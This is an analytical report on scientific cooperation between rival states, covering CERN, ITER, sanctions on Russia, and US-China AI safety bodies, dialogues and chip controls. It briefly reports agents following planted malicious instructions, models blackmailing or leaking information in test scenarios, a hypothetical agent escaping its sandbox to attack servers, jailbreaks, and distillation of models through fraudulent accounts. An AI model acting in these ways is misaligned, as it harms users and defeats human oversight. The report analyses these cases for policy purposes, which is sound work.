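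Scientists who lose partners in one country often find new ones elsewhere. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025), a review of research on scientific cooperation, cites a study by Xie and Freeman of China's joint papers with foreigners. The American share of these papers fell by 15.4 percentage points between 2015 and 2022. The share of other Western countries rose by 10.2 points, and that of India and Middle Eastern countries by 5.2. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that joint American and Chinese research on critical technologies peaked in 2019, but that the United States was still China's largest research partner.

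China's government may have turned inward more than its scientists have. The Quincy Institute notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–20 had a separate programme for international science cooperation, while the next two plans had no separate section on it. The institute warns that this doesn't prove cooperation has become unimportant to Beijing.

### Rules for leaving

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put its place in both CERN and ITER in question at the same time. CERN could end its agreement with Russia by a two-thirds vote before a deadline. ITER's members have no such vote, and Russia still sits on the ITER Council.

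CERN's vote on its agreement with JINR, the laboratory near Moscow, shows how much the default matters. Thirteen of CERN's 23 members voted to end the agreement, three too few, so it renewed automatically. If renewal had instead required a majority vote, the agreement would have ended, because at most ten members could have voted in favour.

Galileo is evidence against the claim that rules about leaving matter more than rules about joining, because China lost its seat through the terms on which it had joined, without Europe giving notice. Entry terms also mattered at CERN, where Russia was an observer, and at ITER, where it was a founding member, because its status in each determined how easily the others could remove it.

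CERN and ITER also differ in more than whether they can expel a member. ITER needs Russian parts more than CERN did, and China and India sit on its Council, so its members might have kept Russia even with an expulsion clause.

Rules for leaving a project mostly determine who its members are. A departing partner keeps the know-how it has gained, so the entry terms matter more for a government mainly worried about know-how.

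### What a boycott cost after the First World War

The best measurements of what happens when scientists stop cooperating come from the boycott that followed the First World War. Allied scientists founded the International Research Council then and used it to exclude scientists from Germany, Austria, Hungary and other defeated countries. Organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and from about half of them in 1924 and 1925. The council ended the boycott in June 1926, but by then the German academies were no longer willing to join. Even so, 106 Germans attended the 1928 world congress of mathematicians, after none had attended in 1920 or 1924.

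In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to study how much scientists depend on recent research from abroad. They collected the papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and identified authors' countries partly from two worldwide lists of university professors. They also used Nobel Prize nominations and the text of 2.5 million American patents.

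Iaria and colleagues first checked whether the First World War had stopped scientists learning about research from the enemy camp. After 1914, the share of references to recent enemy work fell by about 85% relative to references to work from home. If authors had been refusing to cite enemies for political reasons, references to the enemy's pre-war work should have fallen disproportionately too, but they didn't. Iaria and colleagues conclude that scientists probably didn't know about the new research.

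Harvard's library stamps support this explanation. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 in 1917, and still about 100 between 1921 and 1923, when a French journal was arriving as quickly as it had before the war.

They then compared scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on research from different countries. American biochemists had depended on leading research from enemy countries, while American biologists had depended on research from their own country. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for researchers who relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who relied on the top 3%. Scientists cut off from leading foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

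These figures measure the war and the boycott together, so the 30% is not the effect of the boycott alone. Iaria and colleagues tried to remove other effects of the war. Their results held when they allowed for changes specific to each camp and field, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. A boycott today would work differently, because scientists on both sides can read most new papers online. It would mainly cut them off from people and equipment, which are harder to replace.

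### Russian science since 2014

Western governments put economic sanctions on Russia in 2014, eight years before they broke off most official scientific cooperation. In *Geopolitical conflicts, sanctions and international knowledge flows*, Makkonen and Mitze (2023) estimated that the sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions reduced joint publications between EU countries and Russia by at least 15%. They used data for 35 countries up to 2018 and a model that predicts how much two countries would normally publish together. The effect grew over time, even though the sanctions were not aimed at ordinary science.

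The size of the break after 2022 depends on the statistic. Zhang and colleagues found that Russia's output in international journals fell sharply, but the share of its papers with a foreign co-author stayed fairly stable. They concluded that the decline had more to do with conditions inside Russia, such as repression and emigration, than with foreigners refusing to cooperate. They also found a 25% drop between 2022 and 2023 in 30 Russian journals, which is hard to explain by foreign boycotts.

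Particle physics was the exception. Before 2022, Russia always ranked between fifth and seventh among countries by number of papers published with CERN. It fell to eighth in 2022 and sixteenth in 2023, while its agreement with CERN was still in force. However, databases that count papers by institute may exaggerate the fall, because the dispute over author lists delayed papers and removed Russian institutes' names from them.

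Later data from Europe show a similar pattern. According to *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026), the rate at which nine of the EU's older members worked with Russia was largely stable between 2021 and 2024. In physics and astronomy, the rate for projects involving several countries fell from 16.9% to 14.8%, but in medicine it rose slightly. In two-country projects, unlike the older members, the EU's newer members worked with Russia about twice as much as the size of each side's science would predict, and this continued after 2022, according to *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026).

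Russia may have lost more in people than in joint papers after the break. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, tracked scientists through the institutes listed on their papers. More than 5,500 scholars who had left Russia first published from abroad in 2023, and the number publishing inside Russia fell by over 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. Those who left published more on particle physics, while nuclear and plasma physics declined among those who stayed. The numbers are rough, because a scientist who stops publishing for a year drops out of the count, and departures had already begun to rise around 2020. Still, they give some reason to doubt that excluding a rival's institutes keeps its scientists at home.

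### American limits on work with China

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, which it ended in 2022. The department charged few people with espionage, and many of the cases concerned academics who had not disclosed their Chinese posts or income. Health research funders were investigating similar links at about the same time.

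*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans but not Europeans with those who had worked closely with Europeans but not Americans. After 2018, the Americans' former partners received 6% fewer citations a year and published about 9% fewer papers in top journals. By a rough calculation, the lost partnerships reduced China's papers in top journals by about 20% but its total papers by only 4%. The total number of top papers still kept rising.

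*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found little or no decline among researchers in China. The two results may be compatible, because Aghion and colleagues studied scientists who lost American co-authors, while Flynn and colleagues studied scientists who had relied on American publications, which they could still read.

The restrictions also hurt scientists in the United States. Flynn and colleagues found that US researchers with Chinese names became 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing, and that students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. Much of this began in 2016, before the main restrictions, and it affected people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues therefore blame a hostile atmosphere more than the rules.

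Working with China also became a disadvantage in winning grants. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who had worked only with other foreigners. The first group later received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. Scientists who changed their research topic lost less funding, except in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics.

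In *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied the publications of over 113,000 scientists and also found lower productivity among American scientists with Chinese partners. In the fields that the health investigations affected most, both countries published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020, according to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of the study. The pandemic makes the 2020 result hard to interpret.

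The restrictions were meant to stop the transfer of sensitive knowledge, but none of these studies measured whether they did. The studies measured only the losses, so a government could accept all their findings and still think the restrictions worthwhile.

### What five cases cannot show

Galileo, the space station and CERN are well documented partly because trouble between the partners attracted journalists, auditors and historians. A small project in which rivals quietly shared data for twenty years would leave few records to study. The five cases therefore can't show how often joint projects between rivals succeed.

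The column on leaks is the least reliable part of the table. "None on public record" could mean that nothing leaked, that nobody noticed, or that a government knew and kept quiet. A country that has gained a secret has reason to hide it, while its accusers may exaggerate, as critics said the Cox Report did. Ganguli and MacGarvie note that information on industrial espionage is rarely public and would be hard to turn into economic figures anyway. In the 2026 edition, they again describe evidence on the security effects of openness as much thinner than evidence on its economic returns.

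Historians can sometimes measure leaks decades later. The same review cites a study by Glitz and Meyersson of the information East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989. That information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West German industries. This was deliberate spying on companies, but it shows that a transfer can be large even if nobody could have measured it at the time.

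Politics also changed along with the rules. Europe took Galileo fully into public funding in the same years that it lost confidence in China as a partner. American restrictions on China coincided with a trade war, a pandemic and rapid growth in Chinese research. Even economists with data on thousands of scientists disagree about when the break began, and Flynn and colleagues date it two years earlier than Aghion and colleagues. Five cases are too few to separate these influences statistically.

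The cases are also not independent, because the United States, Russia, China and the main European states recur across them and one event can affect several projects. The invasion of Ukraine, for example, accounts for much of the table's information about Russia.

Some of the outcomes in the table could also still change, since ITER's members have yet to decide whether to extend their treaty.

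## Which states belong to today's AI safety bodies

A sixth case is still in progress. Since 2023 governments have set up several bodies to study the dangers of advanced AI, and each time they have had to decide whether to include both the United States and China. Members can share access to AI models, methods for testing them, or opinions about the risks. In the bodies that include both countries, members have so far shared little more than opinions.

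### The network of institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, in San Francisco, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts attended some meetings. Australia and Kenya joined without an institute, so the lack of one can't have been the reason for China's absence.

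The members founded the network with a mission statement, which is much looser than a treaty. Unlike ITER's members, they don't owe a share of the costs, and the network has no equivalent of CERN's two-thirds vote for ending a partnership.

Much of its practical work has been joint testing. Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, perhaps because one words the questions differently or gives the model more attempts. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta, to see where their methods differed. A second exercise compared safety tests in ten languages, including Mandarin. A third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking.

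In these exercises, the members shared methods without having to share secrets. Anyone can download the model weights of Llama 3.1 (the numbers that make up the trained model), so China could have run the same tests on its own.

Membership of the network does not give even friendly governments access to the most advanced models. Access to unreleased models depends on separate agreements between an institute and a company. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and the network's other members took no part.

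The institutes have since changed their names and, to some extent, their purpose. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It still had its ten founding members, and China was still not a member.

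In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It could test them without Chinese help because DeepSeek releases its weights. Agents running on one of the models were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so Chinese developers have some reason to distrust its choice of tests. A shared method would make such results harder to dismiss, but China does not belong to the network that develops one.

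### China's counterpart

The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose Chinese name puts development before safety, introduced itself to foreign officials and researchers in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing organisations and has far fewer staff than the British institute. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research academy under the industry ministry, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety.

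Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to invite. Its members can also test models and publish what they learn. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, for example, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models in July 2025.

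However, the association has no power to make a company hand over a model. That power belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. The assessment deals largely with what a chatbot tells its users, including about politics, whereas the British institute concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A foreign government that wanted to compare tests of unreleased models would therefore have to deal with the regulator as well as the association, and the regulator might not test for the same dangers.

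### Bodies with Americans and Chinese

In November 2023 the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of published research overseen by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments, including China's, have nominated members of its advisory panel, but independent experts write the text and have the final say over it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

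The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second. The second edition was published anyway, and American scientists could still contribute to it. Like CERN's physics, the report relies mainly on published work, so it has no important secrets to protect. But it can only give governments experts' views of the evidence, not anything they can test.

The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members, the most the rules allow from any country. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so governments can't recall them. The panel assesses existing research, covers only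 civilian uses of AI and makes no binding recommendations.

Scientists also meet without their governments. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers from China and the West, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed things that no AI system should do, such as copy itself without human approval or help build weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, researchers at a conference in Singapore, including some from American and Chinese institutions, agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

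Unofficial meetings are easier to arrange than official ones because the participants speak only for themselves, but this also means they can't promise that any company or government will follow their advice. They share opinions and research agendas. A scientist who works for an AI company would usually need its permission to disclose details of an unreleased model.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits of AI. The United States has shown no sign of wanting to join. In September 2025 its representative told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The organization could in principle admit both countries, but its members have yet to write the rules that would govern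 its opinions, methods and access.

China has not chosen between its own proposal and the existing forums. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should play the central role in governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Joe Biden left office. Under Donald Trump, the subject returned as part of trade diplomacy. The two sides discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a meeting in Manhattan, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents.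 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

When Xi Jinping's visit to Washington for the leaders' summit ended that week, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Expectations for the summit had been low. Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

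*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the American term, but the wording of the Chinese text suggests otherwise. The discrepancy is harmless, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has described.

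The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make relations more durable than friendship between two leaders could.

The channel's usefulness depends on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November public statements still hadn't identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

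Suppose an American company is testing an agent that breaks out of its test environment and starts attacking servers in Guangdong. The company tells Washington within an hour. Somebody there has to decide whether the attack is serious enough to report, and somebody in Beijing with the authority to disconnect the servers has to receive the message. Beijing also has to believe the attack was an accident. The warning would be more useful if it described how the agent works, but that would tell China something about what American agents can do.

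The Americans and Soviets settled some of these questions for nuclear weapons in a 1971 agreement. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, using the Moscow–Washington hotline for urgent messages. A serious AI incident is much harder to define than a nuclear detonation, but the two governments could still list a few examples, such as an agent that copies itself to foreign computers.

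A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. An alert about a runaway AI agent might get a quicker response, since China would have an interest in hearing it, but the balloon incident shows that Beijing sometimes refuses contact in protest.

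Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that even a channel that worked well would be used only after something had gone wrong. Abiri argues that China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### The plan to exchange testing methods

In a speech in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China. The two countries would also share practices for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

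Such an exchange would go further than anything else the two governments have announced on AI, because it would involve methods as well as opinions. It could still be modest if "best practices" means published advice on how many times to repeat a test. But the term might also cover the questions an institute uses to find out whether a model can help make a nerve agent, which both governments would be reluctant to share.

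Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods, and it attributes no remarks about AI to Trump.

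Trump told NBC that he and China's leader both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation. The support for guardrails is a change from September, when Trump expected none, but without a definition it commits neither country to anything.

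Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of it from the same interview. One version was that humans should always take part in any military decision that uses AI, and the other was that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

Under the first version, a ship's defences could not shoot down an incoming missile without a person's approval, even with only seconds to react. Under the second, a commander could order an attack and let a machine choose every target after that. Both go further than the commitment of November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither country has explained how the pledge would work. The Chinese account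 of the meeting does not mention military AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September; next exchange by November | Agreed in September; next exchange in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Absent from the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
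| Minimum guardrails | Trump said both leaders favoured them, without a definition | Absent from the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions, or in launching major operations | AI must always remain under human control |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in statements by both governments. The rest may reflect what the leaders told each other in private, but China has not publicly committed to it. It is also unclear whether the dialogue met separately in November or whether the two governments counted the summit as that meeting. On 24 November, Abiri still described the next session as due that month.

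### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips. Developers need thousands of these chips to train an advanced model. American rules already limited which chips China could buy, but Chinese companies could rent time on better ones in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand and use them over the internet.

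To close that route, the new rule requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences for advanced chips, because Washington considers those countries more likely than others to divert the chips to China. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It also formally cancels a global licensing rule from the Biden administration, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in early 2025 without replacing it. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

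The Commerce Department published the rule, but the Treasury, which was running the talks with China, wrote it with the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent saw no contradiction, and told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries would compete over AI while cooperating to reduce its risks. After Shenzhen, he argued that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were using.

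Licensed Chinese buyers can still get the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. Bessent acknowledged that they had ordered few, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. If he is right, that effort resembles China's work on the BeiDou satellite navigation system and the Tiangong space station, which it was building for its own reasons while other states restricted its access to theirs.

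In 1993 the United States made Russia's place on the space station depend on Russia giving up a sale of rocket technology. The texts published in 2026 set no such condition for the dialogue on AI. China did not have to change its behaviour to take part, and it got no relief from chip controls. That made an agreement easier to reach, but it also means neither side would lose much by leaving.

### Entry terms, compartmentalization and expulsion in the AI bodies

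The AI bodies already use some of the instruments that the older projects used.

| Body | American and Chinese roles | What participants share | Entry terms | Compartmentalization | Expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | The United States is a founder; China is outside | Testing methods | Membership for governments that the founders accept | Access to unreleased models stays between an institute and a company | No formal procedure |
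| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese institutions only | Opinions; members publish some methods | Chinese institutions | Regulators keep their own tests separate | Not relevant to rival states |
| International AI Safety Report | China backs it; the United States backed only the first edition | Opinions | Nomination by a government | None needed, since it uses published work | None; a government can stop backing it |
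| UN scientific panel | Two American and two Chinese members | Opinions | Appointment by the General Assembly; at most two members per country | Leaves out military uses | None by a member's own government |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists from both | Opinions | Personal invitation | None formal | Organisers can stop inviting someone |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | China proposed it; the United States has not backed it | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
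| American-Chinese dialogue and channel | Both governments | Opinions; warnings once the channel works; methods if the plan goes ahead | None published | Chip controls are off the agenda | Either side can stop taking part |

Entry terms are the main barrier in the network of AI safety institutes, and they exclude China altogether. The United States similarly kept China off the International Space Station, but the network's ten loosely linked governments can change their policy more easily than the station's partners could amend a treaty.

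The two powers have hardly tested compartmentalization, because they haven't yet exchanged anything that either would need to hide. If their institutes began comparing confidential tests, they would have to decide which results to show and which to withhold, as the designers of information barriers did.

No AI body has expelled a state. The United States has instead reduced its own role by declining to back the second International AI Safety Report and voting against the UN panel, and both continued without its support. The US dialogue with China would end if either country left. It depends heavily on the two leaders continuing to meet, and Reuters reported that they expected to do so again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

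## What a rival could learn from joint AI safety research, and how to limit it

If the United States and China exchange methods for testing AI models, as Scott Bessent said he expected, each will have to decide what to hide from the other. The main danger is a capability leak, in which something shared through cooperation helps a rival build stronger AI systems or misuse them. Partners in the five older projects faced similar dangers, but some of the precautions they took would be less effective for AI because it differs from satellites, reactors and warheads.

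### How AI differs from the older cases

China bought about 20 atomic clocks from Switzerland and still had to learn to make its own, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has a working model and can make more copies at almost no cost. Running the model takes chips, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it. Expelling a rival after it has copied the weights would therefore achieve even less than expulsion did in the older projects, where a departing engineer still had to rebuild things at home.

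The American and Soviet governments owned the bombs they measured in 1988 and could offer each other access to their test sites. The most advanced AI models belong to companies, which guard them from one another as well as from foreign states. A government would have to persuade or compel a company before it could offer a rival access to the company's model.

AI also changes faster than governments negotiate. Washington and Moscow took 16 years to bring their 1974 nuclear test ban treaty into force, while AI developers often replace their best models within months. A test designed around one model may be out of date before two governments agree to run it. The speed does help cooperation in one way, because secrets lose value sooner.

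Finally, safety is harder to separate from performance in AI than in nuclear weapons. A lock makes a nuclear weapon safer without making the explosion any bigger, whereas some AI safety methods also make the AI more capable.

### Safety methods that make models more useful

The best example is training on human feedback. A newly trained language model only continues text, so if someone asks it how to unblock a sink, it may reply with more questions about sinks. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people pick the better of two answers from the model, over many pairs. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

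Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made those systems much better products. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) trained with RLHF to answers from a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance. A state that had taught a rival RLHF in 2020 for the sake of safety would also have taught it how to make a chatbot that people wanted to use.

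Methods for controlling a model can also help a developer with bad aims. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use them for censorship, though it opposes halting the research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour. Such methods would suit a joint project, because a rival could do less harm with them.

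To measure how closely safety and capability are related, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each model. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0% would mean they were unrelated.

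About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The correlations were 62% and 79% for two tests of whether people like a model's answers, and 81% for a well-known test of truthfulness. For comparison, the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82%. But more capable models were more prone to flatter users and somewhat easier to trick into harmful answers. Ren and colleagues call presenting general improvements as progress on safety "safetywashing".

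Studies of newer models find a weaker and less consistent link between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge did better on simulated retail tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Knowledge had almost no relationship with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. With more models added, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, while the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes could be due to chance because the samples are small.

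Other recent tests also gave mixed results on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its tendency to choose unsafe actions. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable agents were generally safer when operating a computer through long tasks.

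Weak correlations suggest that much safety work is separate from building better models, which is encouraging for joint research. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than gains in general capability would predict. But these studies compare finished models, so they can't show what a rival would gain from learning a particular method. Leaking RLHF, for example, would have been serious whatever the correlations were.

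### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues propose a more direct way to judge joint projects, and apply it to four areas of research. They ask whether the work would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than the other partner, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance for sabotage. A state might worry about general advances even if both sides gained equally, because it had hoped to gain alone.

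| Area | Advances capabilities in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
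| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against the last two.

Verification is relatively low-risk because it checks a developer's existing claims, such as how much computing power a training run used. This doesn't improve the model, and partners can limit the checks to facts that both already know. Designing the checks is riskier. Engineers who build a monitor into an AI chip need to understand the chip, inspectors in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner could hide a flaw in the monitor and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

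Protocols mostly contain common knowledge, such as what counts as an AI incident or what a company's safety plan should contain. The main danger is political, because governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a stronger model as easily as to run a safety experiment, and could also tamper with the cluster. But if both partners ran it, each might notice the other misusing it.

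Less obviously, sharing evaluation techniques may help a rival improve its models. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers need ways of getting its best performance, called elicitation techniques. One early technique, adding the instruction to "think step by step", greatly improved answers to many questions, and developers have since built it into some of their models. A reliable test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

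The ranking is imperfect because its ratings are the researchers' judgments and depend on how narrowly partners define the work. Instructions for testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent, for example, would count as a protocol but carry all the risks of an evaluation. Verification may also be harder than its rating suggests, since the Trilateral Initiative's partners never settled how to authenticate their equipment.

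The four areas also leave out methods for training models to behave well, where the RLHF problem arises. Bucknall and colleagues chose not to weigh the benefits, so their ranking favours work that is safe to share even if it achieves little. For example, a joint definition of an AI incident would leak almost nothing, but a shared test for knowledge of biological weapons might prevent a catastrophe in both countries.

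The April 2025 framework's reasons for its rating of evaluations concern techniques, measurements and expert knowledge. Since then, American companies and agencies have described large-scale copying that works more directly, through a model's answers.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights or need to know how its makers trained it. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

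In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

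Some of DeepSeek's prompts were more useful than their number suggests. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would teach a student model how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves. Others had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

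In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got around American firms' ban on Chinese users through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched to another route when one was blocked.

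China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American developers use too.

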